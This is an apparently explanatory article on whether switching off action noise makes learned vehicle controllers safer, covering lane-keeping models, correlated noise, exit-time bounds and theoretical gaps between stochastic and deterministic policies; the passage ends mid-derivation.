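# Deterministic and stochastic control policies for vehicles, and whether removing action noise makes them safer

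## Policies, action noise and the argument for removing it

A learned vehicle controller is a program, usually a neural network, that converts measurements of a vehicle and its surroundings into commands such as a steering angle or an acceleration. Engineers often build these controllers with reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, mostly in a simulator, and receives a numerical score for them. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers call the resulting rule for turning inputs into actions a policy.

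A deterministic policy returns one fixed action for each input. A stochastic policy returns a probability distribution, and the computer draws an action from it at random, often many times a second. Many engineers train with randomness, because learning needs varied experience, then switch it off before deployment, because they regard random actions in a moving vehicle as a safety risk. Whether switching it off makes the vehicle safer depends on several claims about how vehicles move and what training optimises.

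### One car in its lane

In a simple example, a car travels at 90 km/h on a straight motorway. Twenty times a second, its controller receives an observation consisting of the car's offset y from the lane centre in metres (positive to the left), its heading error ψ in degrees (the angle between the car's nose and the lane, also positive to the left) and its speed. The controller returns an action, which here is only the angle of the front wheels. Real systems take in more information. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Jia and Weng (2018) trained a car in the racing simulator TORCS on 29 sensor values, 19 of them distances to the edge of the track, and their network returned acceleration, brake and steering.

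After each action the car receives a reward, a number that encodes what the designers want. In slightly changed notation, Wang and colleagues used

r = v cos ψ − α v sin ψ − c |d| − β v |d|

where v is the speed, d is the distance from the middle of the track as a share of its width, and α, β and c are weights. The formula pays for speed along the track and charges for speed across it and for straying from the middle, with an extra charge for straying fast. It has no term for hitting another car.

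Training maximises the expected return over a run rather than the reward of a single step. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and twenty steps a second, a reward one second away counts for 82% of its value and a reward ten seconds away for 13%. A steering command that slightly lowers the reward now but prevents a drift towards the barrier can therefore increase the expected return.

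The car also operates in closed loop, so each action changes what the controller observes next. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a policy drove a simulated car at 20 Hz with nobody to correct it, making 72,000 consecutive decisions an hour. The car reportedly drove for hours without a collision, though on empty roads and without a logged benchmark. Small errors can build up over that many decisions, but the policy also has a chance to correct them at each one.

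### Fixed actions, random actions

Write s for the controller's input and a for the action. A deterministic policy is a function, a = μ(s). For the lane-keeping car, a simple one is

μ(s) = −0.6 y − 0.3 ψ

with the result in degrees. If the car is half a metre left of centre and parallel to the lane, the policy returns −0.3°, a slight turn to the right, every time.

A stochastic policy is a distribution, and the computer draws from it: a ~ π(·|s). The notation covers very different behaviour. A policy that goes left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half is stochastic, and so is one whose steering trembles slightly around a fixed value. The trembling kind is the common case in continuous control, and it has a simple form:

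a = μ(s) + ε

where ε is the action noise. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, speak of a white-noise policy when ε averages zero, has limited variance and comes from a fresh, independent draw at every step. Switching off the noise then means setting ε to zero and deploying μ, which is also the mean action of the stochastic policy.

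Suppose ε follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3°. When the car is half a metre left of centre, it still steers right on average, but about 16% of the steering commands are above zero and turn the wheels left. At 20 Hz, that happens roughly three times a second, for a twentieth of a second each time. How far each of these commands moves the car depends on the car's speed and inertia and on the commands that follow.

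A real car's sensors miss things that matter for the next step, such as a pedestrian behind a van or ice under fresh snow. This is called partial observability, and the simplest theory leaves it out by assuming that the input s contains everything relevant. Under partial observability, two situations that call for different actions can produce the same input, and a deterministic policy that uses only the current input must then take the same action in both.

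### Where else randomness comes from

Removing ε does not make the drive repeatable, because randomness also enters from the world and from the computer.

Gusts, sensor errors and other drivers all vary from one run to the next. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, keep this separate from the policy in one of their examples, where the next state is

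sₜ₊₁ = B₀sₜ + B₁aₜ + ωₜ

The matrices B₀ and B₁ describe how the system moves, and ωₜ is random disturbance, which remains when a deterministic policy chooses aₜ. Traffic is harder to model than wind, and *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) treats the unpredictable behaviour of other road users as a reason to doubt the standard model altogether, since the next state may depend on more than the current state and action. Testers can fix some of these conditions in simulation. The formulation in *SPHINX* (2026) specifies the road layout, traffic controls, starting positions and behaviour patterns of the surrounding traffic, but a policy still yields a distribution of trajectories.

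The computer's contribution is usually much smaller. Computer arithmetic rounds, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A graphics processor that splits a long sum across thousands of threads may add the parts in a different order each time, so the same recorded input can produce slightly different steering commands. Timing has a larger effect, because the controller may act on the previous camera frame if a new one arrives late. A policy that is deterministic on paper is therefore only nearly deterministic in the vehicle, unless the engineers also fix the order of computation and the timing.

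### Why training explores, and what the methods learn

A car that always steers −0.3° when it is half a metre off centre produces no data about −0.1° or −0.6°. The training algorithm can compare only actions the car has tried, so the car has to vary its actions, which is called exploration. Changes to the network during training provide some variation, but *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024), which concerns a laboratory balancing device, reports that the learning rate is usually too low for them to provide enough. Its controller therefore runs as policy plus noise in training and as policy alone in application. The noise is correlated, meaning that each value is a shrunken copy of the previous one plus a new random part. Correlated noise pushes in one direction for a while, so it moves a heavy object further than white noise, which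 keeps reversing.

Some methods learn a deterministic policy and add noise to its output. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best known of these methods, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following μ afterwards. The actor, which is μ, shifts its output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The critic can learn about μ from actions that μ would not have returned, so designers can choose the exploration noise independently of the learning algorithm. Lillicrap and colleagues used correlated noise in training and none in testing.

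TD3, a successor, keeps this arrangement. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) added white noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each action during training and evaluated the policy every 5,000 steps without exploration noise. They found no benefit from correlated noise. They also warned that deterministic policies can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic's estimate, where actions score well only because the estimate is wrong. To counter this, they added noise to the calculation that trains the critic, so that similar actions receive similar values. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on TD3.

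The other family learns the distribution of actions itself. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) train simulated robots with PPO (proximal policy optimization), using a network that outputs the mean of a normal distribution whose spread can also vary. PPO draws actions from this distribution, estimates how much better or worse each turned out than expected, and makes the better ones more probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive for large changes in a single update. An optional bonus rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. SAC (soft actor-critic), from *Soft Actor-Critic* by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), makes entropy part of the goal. Training maximises the sum of reward plus α times entropy, which favours a policy that is as random as the task allows.

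The difference matters when the action noise is turned off. In DDPG, the critic evaluates the same policy that is deployed. PPO and SAC train the policy to perform well with its randomness included, and an engineer who wants to remove the noise extracts the mean action afterwards. Haarnoja and colleagues found that using the mean action generally gave higher returns on a simulated walking task, but they cautioned that it is not necessarily the action with the highest return.

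*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) uses both constructions, as alternative ways to generate training data. Newer policy types offer a similar choice. In *At the Limit*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a small simulated car to drift with a policy that builds each action by solving an equation step by step. The equation includes a random term during exploration, and after training the controller can run with or without it. However, policies of this kind usually start from a randomly drawn point, so making the response fully deterministic would also require fixing that point.

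### The argument for switching the noise off

Montenegro and colleagues make the safety case most directly. They write that exploration noise limits the use of these learning methods in autonomous driving, industrial plants and robotic controllers, because stochastic policies typically do not meet the "*reliability*, *safety*, and *traceability* standards" of such applications. The usual response, they write, is to learn a stochastic policy and deploy its deterministic version. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on problems with explicit limits on harm or cost, repeats that real-world problems often demand a deterministic policy for these reasons. Both papers take this demand as given and study how to meet it. Neither passage names a particular standard or reports a test that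 a stochastic policy failed.

Rozada and colleagues similarly call random actions "often prohibitive in practice, especially in safety-critical domains". McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, asks readers to imagine a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes or runs out of fuel, and describes deterministic policies as "inherently predictable". The random lane changes come from a stochastic policy, but the car runs out of fuel because of a constraint that holds only on average over many trips. A car with a deterministic policy under the same constraint could also run out of fuel.

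Another motive for removing action noise is to improve performance rather than safety. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, a guide for users of the popular software library Stable Baselines3, recommends the deterministic setting when evaluating policies such as PPO's because it "frequently leads to better performance". The chapter is still in the manual for release 2.9.0, issued in June (Stable Baselines3, 2026). Performance there means the average reward per run, and a policy with a higher average can still crash on rare occasions.

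None of these authors sets the safety argument out in steps. Put together, it needs roughly the following premises:

1. Action noise causes unsafe actions that the same policy would avoid without it.
2. The policy without noise is otherwise as good as the policy that training produced.
3. Driving never needs a random choice.
4. Engineers can test a fixed response more easily, and trace a failure back to its cause.

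The claim that noise causes unsafe actions means only that a policy is less safe than the same policy without noise. The noiseless policy may still be unsafe. For example, the car that Wang and colleagues trained had never met another vehicle in training and did not learn to avoid collisions with its rivals, and changing the noise would not have taught it to. The benefit of removing noise also depends on how much harm the noise was doing, which could be very little for a slight tremor in the steering.

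Whether the noiseless policy is otherwise as good depends on the particular trained controller. Let J_A be the expected return with action noise and J_D the expected return of the same policy with the noise switched off. In terms of return, the premise holds if J_D is at least about as high as J_A. Montenegro and colleagues prove results about the gap between the two under smoothness assumptions. The premise could fail if, for example, a policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, because its mean action would be to go straight ahead, toward the obstacle.

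The claim that driving never needs a random choice is broader, since it concerns the best possible policy. It could be true even if a given PPO policy drives badly when it always takes its mean action. Rozada and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic policies can fall short in constrained problems with finitely many states and actions, but argue that they lose nothing in continuous problems with enough natural disturbance. Practitioners also disagree about this. In *Deploying a learned policy under "explore=False / True"*, a thread on the forum for the RLlib library, one contributor advises keeping the random draws in deployment whenever the optimal policy is stochastic. This directly contradicts the Stable Baselines3 advice, though it is one person's opinion, given without data.

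A deterministic policy is easier to test and trace, which could justify using one even if the noise were harmless, provided the change had few drawbacks elsewhere. Such a policy is repeatable, meaning the same input gives the same output, but it can still be unpredictable. Xiong and Liu (2023), in *Combining Policy Gradient and Safety-Based Control for Autonomous Driving*, chose a deterministic policy and still warned that learned policies may make unpredictable decisions in unfamiliar scenes. Their worry is that nobody can foresee what the policy will do in a new scene, and repeatability helps only after someone has tried that scene once.

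All four premises concern the deployed vehicle and leave open how to train it. Wang and colleagues did not separate the two questions. They chose DDPG partly because random exploration in driving might have terrible consequences, but DDPG also explores with random actions, and early in training their simulated car frequently hit the wall. An engineer who accepts the whole argument can still train with noise on every action, or draw the network's parameters at random once per run and use the resulting deterministic policy until the run ends. Rozada and colleagues learn a deterministic policy directly, without adding noise. According to Montenegro and colleagues' 2025 paper, this method relies on randomness in the environment for exploration and may explore too little where the environment is not random enough.

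## How random actions move a vehicle

The first premise of the safety argument is that action noise causes unsafe actions the same policy would otherwise avoid. A single wrong steering command barely changes a car's path, so the risk depends mostly on how the effects of many commands add up while the controller corrects them.

### One wrong command and its correction

In gentle driving, a car turns at a rate of v tan δ / L, where v is its speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a wheelbase of 2.7 m, a steering error of 1° turns the car at 7.4° per second. If the controller makes ten decisions a second, the error lasts 0.1 s and leaves the car pointing about 0.74° off course. By then the car has moved only 1.3 cm sideways, but it keeps drifting at 0.26 m/s until the controller corrects its heading.

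The drift grows with the square of the speed, because a faster car turns further in 0.1 s and moves sideways faster for each degree of heading error. The same steering error causes a drift of 0.58 m/s at 30 m/s and less than 3 mm/s at a parking speed of 2 m/s.

A simple model of the correction needs one equation. Let e(k) be the heading error in degrees at step k, and n(k) the steering noise in degrees:

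e(k+1) = a e(k) + b n(k)

Here b is 0.74, the heading error that one degree of noise adds in one step. The number a is the fraction of the heading error that remains after one step of correction. With a = 0.9, the controller removes a tenth of the error each step, leaving about a third after one second. A single 1° noise error then moves the car about 0.26 m sideways before the heading error has decayed, unless the controller also steers back towards the lane centre.

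Now let the noise be white, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each draw is independent of the error already present, so their product averages zero. If V is the long-run variance of the error, squaring both sides of the equation and averaging gives V = a²V + b²σ², and therefore

V = b²σ² / (1 − a²)

With σ = 0.3° and a = 0.9, the heading error has a standard deviation of about 0.51°, which corresponds to a drift of 0.18 m/s. Correction keeps the standard deviation steady. Without it (a = 1), the variance would grow by b²σ² at every step, and the standard deviation would reach 42° after an hour.

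### Smoother noise, larger errors

Correlated noise changes less from one command to the next, so it looks gentler. A common form, the discrete version of Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, is

n(k+1) = ρ n(k) + √(1 − ρ²) w(k)

where w(k) is a fresh normal draw with standard deviation σ and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring values. The square root keeps the standard deviation of n at σ whatever ρ is, so the comparison with white noise is fair.

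The existing error and the next noise value now tend to have the same sign, because earlier noise in the same direction produced the error. Let C be the average of their product. Multiplying the two equations and averaging gives C = aρC + bρσ², so C = bρσ² / (1 − aρ). The variance of the error picks up an extra term, V = a²V + b²σ² + 2abC, which works out as

V = b²σ² (1 + aρ) / [(1 − a²)(1 − aρ)]

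The variance of the heading error is (1 + aρ)/(1 − aρ) times its value under white noise, or about 9.5 times for a = ρ = 0.9. The standard deviation rises from 0.51° to 1.57° because the noise now pushes the vehicle one way for about a second at a time, even though the individual steering errors are no larger than before.

Researchers who study exploration consider the same effect an advantage. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends correlated noise where actions accumulate over time, because uncorrelated noise produces more actions that "undo" earlier progress. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) notes that reaching more states can help or harm learning, depending on the task. According to *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), earlier comparisons found that moderate correlation worked best in training. For a deployed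 car, reaching more states has no benefit and means larger deviations in the lane.

On a road, the limit that matters is on the car's offset from the lane centre, so this calculation tracks offset and heading together. It uses the steering rule from the earlier example, −0.6y − 0.3ψ, at 20 m/s with ten decisions a second. White noise of 0.3° makes the offset vary with a standard deviation of about 0.095 m. Correlated noise of the same size, with ρ = 0.9, gives about 0.34 m. The variance is 13 times as large as with white noise, because the offset accumulates the heading error and so responds even more strongly to slow noise than the heading does.

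A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. The lane line is nine standard deviations away with the white noise but two and a half with the correlated noise, which would make the car touch a line roughly once every hundred seconds. Whether 0.3° of action noise is harmless or dangerous in this example depends on its correlation, which a designer who compares only the size of the noise could easily overlook.

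### Rare draws and unlucky runs

A normal distribution has no largest value, so a controller that draws from it often will occasionally draw extreme ones. At ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, a draw more than 4 standard deviations from the mean occurs about 2.3 times an hour, and one more than 5 away occurs about once every 48 hours of driving. In a fleet of a thousand cars that each drive an hour a day, draws beyond 5 standard deviations would occur about 20 times a day. Correlation between successive draws does not change these long-run averages, but it groups the extreme values together, so each extreme episode lasts longer.

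A single extreme draw affects only one command. With σ = 0.3°, a draw of 5 standard deviations causes a steering error of 1.5° for a tenth of a second, which moves the example car about 0.12 m off line before the controller brings it back.

A vehicle is more likely to leave its lane because of a run of moderate draws in the same direction than because of one extreme draw. Jung (2012), in *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes*, studied how long models of this kind take to leave a region when the noise is normal and small. Part of the proof identifies the most likely sequence of noise values that reaches the boundary. For the one-equation model with a = 0.9, the last noise value in that sequence contributes 19% of the distance, the one before it 15%, the one before that 12%, and so on. A filter that removes only the most extreme single draws would let such a sequence through.

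Jung also gives a usable bound. If the error starts at zero, stays normally distributed around zero and never has a variance above V, the probability of reaching a distance d within N steps is at most

2N exp(−d² / 2V)

For the car with white noise of 0.3°, the formula gives about one in three trillion for an hour of driving. With the correlated noise, it gives a number above 1, which puts no useful limit on the probability.

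The exponential makes the frequency of rare departures extremely sensitive to the size of the noise. Jung simulated a two-variable process 100 times at each of several noise levels. The average time to leave the region was about 84 steps at a noise level of 0.12 and about 6,000,000 steps at 0.05. Cutting the noise by slightly more than half therefore kept the process in the region about 70,000 times longer. An engineer who has a reason to keep some noise can still benefit greatly from reducing it.

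Action noise that hardly affects ordinary driving can still make lane departures much more frequent. Suppose that gusts and sensor errors alone make the car's offset vary with a standard deviation of 0.20 m. Because the variances of independent disturbances add, white action noise of 0.3° raises the standard deviation only to 0.22 m, a change a passenger would scarcely notice. But it makes lane departures roughly five times as frequent. This supports the first premise, though the car would still sometimes leave its lane without action noise.

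Such departures are hard to see in a short test. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Quer and Ribera Borrell, 2023) describes systems that take, on average, orders of magnitude longer to leave a region than to make their ordinary movements. Direct simulation of these systems often gives estimates with a large variance.

### Unbounded and bounded noise

If the example car drives forever, normally distributed noise will eventually take it out of its lane, however small the noise is. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) illustrates the problem with a system whose next position is the control input plus a normally distributed random number with standard deviation 1. The safe region runs from −1 to 1. Even if the controller aims for the middle at every step, which is the best it can do, the system has at least a 30% chance of leaving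 the safe region at each step.

A car has much better odds, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose that from every point in the safe region, the car has at least probability p of leaving within some fixed number of steps. The probability that it stays inside for K such periods is then at most (1 − p)^K, which shrinks to zero as K grows, even if p is one in a billion. The argument requires a bounded region and noise that can push the car out of it from anywhere inside, whatever the controller does. Normally distributed steering noise meets the second condition in the linear model, since a long enough run of large draws in one direction overcomes any correction.

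The argument fails if part of the region is absorbing. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) defines a set as absorbing if a system inside it remains there at the next step with probability 1. Bounded noise can create such a set. If the steering noise never exceeds m in either direction, the heading error in the one-equation model obeys |e(k+1)| ≤ a|e(k)| + bm, so an error that starts within bm/(1 − a) stays within it.

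For the example car's offset, the corresponding calculation gives a steering noise limit of about 0.5°. Within that limit, the car never leaves its 0.85 m margin, provided that it starts in the lane centre and nothing else disturbs it. This holds for both white and correlated noise because the calculation is based on the worst possible sequence. A limit of 0.9°, or three standard deviations, is too loose because some noise sequences could still carry the car 1.5 m off centre. If the draws are independent and can come close to the limit, such a sequence will eventually occur.

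Worst-case guarantees of this kind are common in control engineering, but they require a known bound on the disturbance, which engineers often do not have. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that most work on safe control under uncertainty assumes disturbances with known bounds, whereas common methods of estimating a vehicle's position lead to unbounded ones. Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares (2025), in *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems*, likewise say that robust control loses its effectiveness when the noise distribution is unbounded. Action noise is easier to deal with than wind because the designer chooses it, and can clip the draws or use a distribution with fixed end points, such as the Beta distribution. A steering mechanism also has physical stops, but at tens of degrees they are far too wide to keep a car in its lane.

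In theory, a continuous-time controller can keep a system inside a bounded region with probability 1 despite unbounded noise, if its correction grows fast enough near the boundary. Clark and Fan (2023) proved this in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, which also corrected a published theorem that guaranteed safety under too weak a condition. Their counterexample is a particle that moves purely at random and has to stay above zero. It satisfies the theorem's condition but can still fall below zero. For noise of constant strength, a correction proportional to 1/h, where h is the distance to the boundary, works if the constant of proportionality is large enough. A correction proportional to 1/√h does not work, although it also becomes infinite at the boundary. This method is not available to a car, because its steering has a maximum angle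 and its controller acts only at intervals.

Engineers who cannot rule out a vehicle leaving the safe region can limit the probability that it does so over a fixed time. Cosner and colleagues bound this probability over K steps, using both the variance of the disturbance and a limit on how much worse than expected a single step can turn out. Noise that rarely comes near its limit therefore counts for less than it would in a worst-case analysis. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) also uses the probability of exit over a finite time, because normally distributed disturbances make a permanent guarantee difficult.

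Esmaeili and colleagues define a system as safe in probability if, at each moment, it has at least a 1 − ε chance of being in the safe set. With ε = 0.001 and ten steps a second, a car could meet this definition and still spend an average of 36 steps an hour outside the set. Requiring at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the set at all during the hour would be far stricter.

### Linear dynamics and squared costs

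Removing the noise is a pure gain in the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The system is linear and the cost is the sum of squared errors and squared control inputs. With a single variable x, a control input u, action noise n and an outside disturbance w, the system is

x(k+1) = f x(k) + g [u(k) + n(k)] + w(k)

and each step costs qx² + r(u + n)². The numbers f and g describe the system, while q and r are weights. Suppose that the best achievable future cost from x has the form Px² plus a constant. Averaging over the noise gives the expected cost of choosing u now and acting optimally afterwards:

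qx² + ru² + P(fx + gu)² + (r + Pg²)σ² + Pσ_w² + a constant

The cross terms vanish because n and w average zero and are independent of everything else. The two noise terms do not contain u, so the same u minimises the expression with and without noise. This u is always a fixed multiple of x, and control engineers call the multiplier the feedback gain. The action noise adds (r + Pg²)σ² to the expression at each step and brings no benefit.

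The general results have the same form. *Logarithmic Regret in Adaptive Control of Noisy Linear Quadratic Regulator Systems* (2022) shows that the minimum long-run cost under outside noise equals the noise variance times a constant that depends on the system. For noise added to the control input, *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020) bounds the extra cost by a term proportional to the noise variance. Halving the standard deviation of the action noise thus removes three quarters of the extra cost. The second premise of the safety argument also holds in this setting, since the best policy is the one without noise.

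An average of squared errors may be a poor measure of safety, because safety depends on rare bad runs. *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization* (Jang, 2026) analyses a version of the problem that puts the total cost inside an exponential before averaging, so that rare high-cost runs weigh more heavily. The best gain in this version normally depends on the outside noise, but Jang proved that it does not depend on the action noise, as long as the cost counts the action the system receives, noise included. Here too, removing the action noise lowers the cost without changing the best gain.

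But the extra cost is no longer proportional to the variance. In Jang's example of a system that runs for a single step, raising the action-noise variance fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, raises the added cost slightly more than sixfold, from 0.21 to 1.31. Above a variance of about 1.22, the cost is infinite. A risk-averse designer therefore has a stronger reason to remove large noise than the ordinary calculation suggests.

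Jang also showed that the best gain changes with the noise if the cost counts only the intended action, or averages the cost of the action over the noise before applying the exponential. In the one-step example, an action-noise variance of 0.5 moves the best gain from −0.51 to −0.57, so the controller corrects more strongly. An engineer who optimised that controller with noise and then switched the noise off would be left with a gain chosen for the noisy case.

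The calculation also leaves out any benefit the noise might have. Jang's main example is a defence against replay attacks, in which an intruder feeds old sensor readings to the controller. The controller adds a small random signal that the intruder cannot see to its commands, then checks whether the readings respond to it, which old readings do not. More noise makes the attack easier to detect but worsens control, so the designer has to balance the two.

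### Jerk, wear and comfort

Even when steering noise leaves a car well within its lane, it can make the ride uncomfortable. At 20 m/s, each degree of steering produces a sideways acceleration of 2.6 m/s². White noise of 0.3° changes the command by a typical 0.42° every tenth of a second. If the car followed instantly, its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) would typically be about 11 m/s³. Correlated noise with ρ = 0.9 would reduce that to 3.5 m/s³. In this example, the correlated noise is about three times smoother but takes the car more than three times as far off line. In a real car, the tyres, suspension and steering motor soften the jerk, but the motor has to work harder to follow the commands.

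A policy can steer erratically even without action noise. In *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen used TD3 to train five deterministic policies to overtake a slower car on a simulated motorway. All five learned to overtake, but only two did so smoothly. The other three rapidly varied the sideways position they requested from a lower-level controller. De Cooman and colleagues warn that such commands can wear down or damage critical components, and that they severely affect passenger comfort. The oscillations also came and went during training, so a policy that drove smoothly might stop doing so within a few episodes.

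To reduce the oscillation, they trained the policies further with a penalty for differences between successive actions. Afterward, one of the five policies still oscillated, but only for a fraction of the time. They also cite earlier work by Mysore and colleagues, who found that PPO and SAC policies seemed to become relatively smooth without such a penalty. How an engineer trains a policy can therefore matter as much for comfort and wear as whether its actions are random.

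Rapid steering oscillation has little effect on the car's position. In the formula for correlated noise, a negative ρ describes values that tend to alternate in sign. With ρ = −0.9, the variance of the heading error falls to about a tenth of its white-noise value, even though the steering is rougher. A test that measured only lane position could therefore miss the rough steering.

### Sliding tyres and biased policies

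The linear model assumes that the car turns in proportion to the steering angle and that correction always works equally well. Both assumptions fail when the error is large. At 20 m/s, a steering error of 5° would require a sideways acceleration of about 13 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can supply on a dry road, so the car would slide. On ice, an error of 1° could be enough. Correction depends on the same tyres, so it weakens too. If the surviving share of a deviation rises from 0.9 to 0.97, the variance under white noise more than triples. If it reaches 1, the formula no longer applies. The model is therefore most likely to understate the danger when errors are large or the road is slippery.

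In *Exit times for some nonlinear autoregressive processes*, Högnäs and Jung (2019) derived upper limits on the average time some nonlinear systems with small noise take to leave an interval. A safety case needs a lower limit, because an upper limit doesn't show that the system will stay safe for any minimum time on average. Finding a lower limit for a particular car and neural network usually requires extensive simulation.

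The model also assumes that the policy would steer correctly without the noise. Suppose the network has learned to steer 0.1° too far to the left on a straight road. This error never reverses, so it behaves like noise with a correlation of 1. With the steering rule used above, the car settles about 17 cm left of the lane centre, where the correction balances the error. White noise three times as large moves the same car by a typical 9.5 cm, and removing that noise would not change the 17 cm offset.

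## Learning with noise and deploying without it: what the theory guarantees

In the linear-quadratic problem, the best policy is the same with and without action noise, so an engineer can train with noise and then remove it without losing performance. A neural network that drives a car has no such guarantee, because methods such as PPO and SAC train it to score well with action noise. The second premise of the safety argument is that the policy without noise is otherwise as good as the one training produced. Whether that holds depends on how much the policy's return can change when the noise is removed.

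### The deterministic policy gradient

Some algorithms avoid the question by improving the deterministic policy directly. Silver and colleagues derived the formula for this in 2014, and DDPG and TD3 both build on it. Write θ for the adjustable numbers in the policy, its parameters. Up to a constant factor, the direction in which to change them is

∇J_D(θ) = average over states s of [ ∇_θ μ_θ(s) × ∇_a Q(s, a) ], with the second slope taken at a = μ_θ(s)

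Q(s, a) is the critic's estimate of the return after action a. The gradient ∇_a Q is the rate at which that estimate changes with the action, and ∇_θ μ_θ is the rate at which the action changes with the parameters. The average is over the states the policy itself visits.

Suppose the lane-keeping car steers by the rule −θ₁y − θ₂ψ, with θ₁ = 0.6 and θ₂ = 0.3. Half a metre left of centre (y = 0.5) and parallel to the lane (ψ = 0), it steers −0.3°. Raising θ₁ changes this command by −0.5 times the increase. Suppose also that the critic's slope here is −2 per degree, so steering a little further right would raise the return. Multiplying −0.5 by −2 gives +1, so this state favours a higher θ₁, which means a stronger correction. Other states may favour a lower θ₁, and the update follows the average across states.

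The formula contains no random action, but the critic still needs data from varied actions to learn its slope with respect to the action. If the car always follows μ, a critic equal to V(s), some function of the state alone, fits the records exactly as well as one equal to V(s) + 5(a − μ(s)), because the extra term is zero for every recorded action. But their slopes are 0 and 5, and the actor uses only the slope. Random actions on either side of μ(s) provide the data needed to distinguish the two critics.

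Because of this outside noise, the training states come from the noisy car, while the formula requires the states that μ would visit. According to Montenegro and colleagues, practical algorithms largely ignore this mismatch. They add that DDPG is very sensitive to its settings, and that convergence proofs are recent and cover only convergence to a policy that no small change improves, which could still be a poor one.

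### Noise on the actions, noise on the parameters

Montenegro and colleagues analyse the simpler alternative of training a stochastic policy and then switching off the noise. In their white-noise model, the noise ε does not depend on the state and satisfies E‖ε‖² ≤ dσ², where d is the number of components of ε and σ is the noise level. They hold σ fixed during training.

The noise can be added to the actions or to the policy's parameters. With parameter noise, the noise ε is drawn once per run, and the car follows the deterministic policy μ_{θ+ε} for the whole run.

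The two kinds of noise make the car drive very differently. Parameter noise might change θ₁ from 0.6 to 0.7 for a whole run, so the car corrects somewhat more strongly but steers smoothly. If it starts in the lane centre on a straight road without gusts, it stays there, because every version of the rule gives zero steering at zero error. Action noise would push it off line at once. However, with a parameter-noise standard deviation of 0.3, about one draw in 44 makes θ₁ negative, and for the whole run the car then responds to any sideways offset by steering further away from the centre.

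In both cases, the noisy return is an average of noise-free returns:

J_P(θ) = E[ J_D(θ + ε) ]

J_A(θ) = E[ J_D(μ_θ + ε₀, μ_θ + ε₁, μ_θ + ε₂, …) ]

J_P is the return with parameter noise. J_A is the return with action noise, where each run counts as a run of a deterministic policy that changes from step to step. Training with noise therefore optimizes a smoothed version of the deployed policy's return.

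### The bound on the gap

How much the blur matters depends on how steep the landscape is. The main assumption is that J_D is Lipschitz, which means that a change of a given size in the policy's actions changes the return by at most a constant times that size. Let L be the sum of these constants over all steps of a run. Montenegro and colleagues then prove that

|J_D(θ) − J_A(θ)| ≤ L √d σ

for every θ, where d is the number of action components, such as steering and acceleration. The proof is short. Each noisy run differs from the noise-free policy by the draws ε₀, ε₁ and so on, each draw changes the return by at most its size times a constant, and the average size of a draw is at most √d σ. The same inequality holds for parameter noise, with the number of parameters in place of the number of action components and a different constant.

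A second result bounds the return lost by optimizing a policy with noise and deploying it without. Let θ_A be the parameters with the highest noisy return. With the noise off, their return is at most 2L√d σ below that of the best deterministic policy in the same family. The factor of two arises because noise may lower the return of the best deterministic policy and raise that of θ_A, each by up to L√d σ.

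The dependence on σ cannot be improved in general. In the example that proves this, the return rises to a sharp peak with slope L on one side and falls with slope L/2 on the other. Because the return drops faster on the steep side, the best noisy policy moves σ/√3 towards the gentle side. It stays there when the noise is switched off, and its return is about 0.29Lσ below the peak. Similarly, a car that learned to drive beside a wall while its steering trembled would keep more distance than it needs once the trembling stops, which would lower its return but not its safety.

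These results only partly support the second premise. The bound limits the size of the gap between J_D and J_A, but J_D may be higher or lower than J_A. The bound also shrinks in proportion to σ, whereas the extra cost in the linear-quadratic problem shrinks in proportion to σ², because that problem's landscape has no sharp peaks.

The constant can be enormous. Montenegro and colleagues derive a value for L from two properties of the task. The reward must change by at most L_r per unit of action, and the logarithm of the probability of any next state by at most L_p per unit of action. If rewards lie between −R and R, then

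L = L_p R / (1 − γ)² + L_r / (1 − γ)

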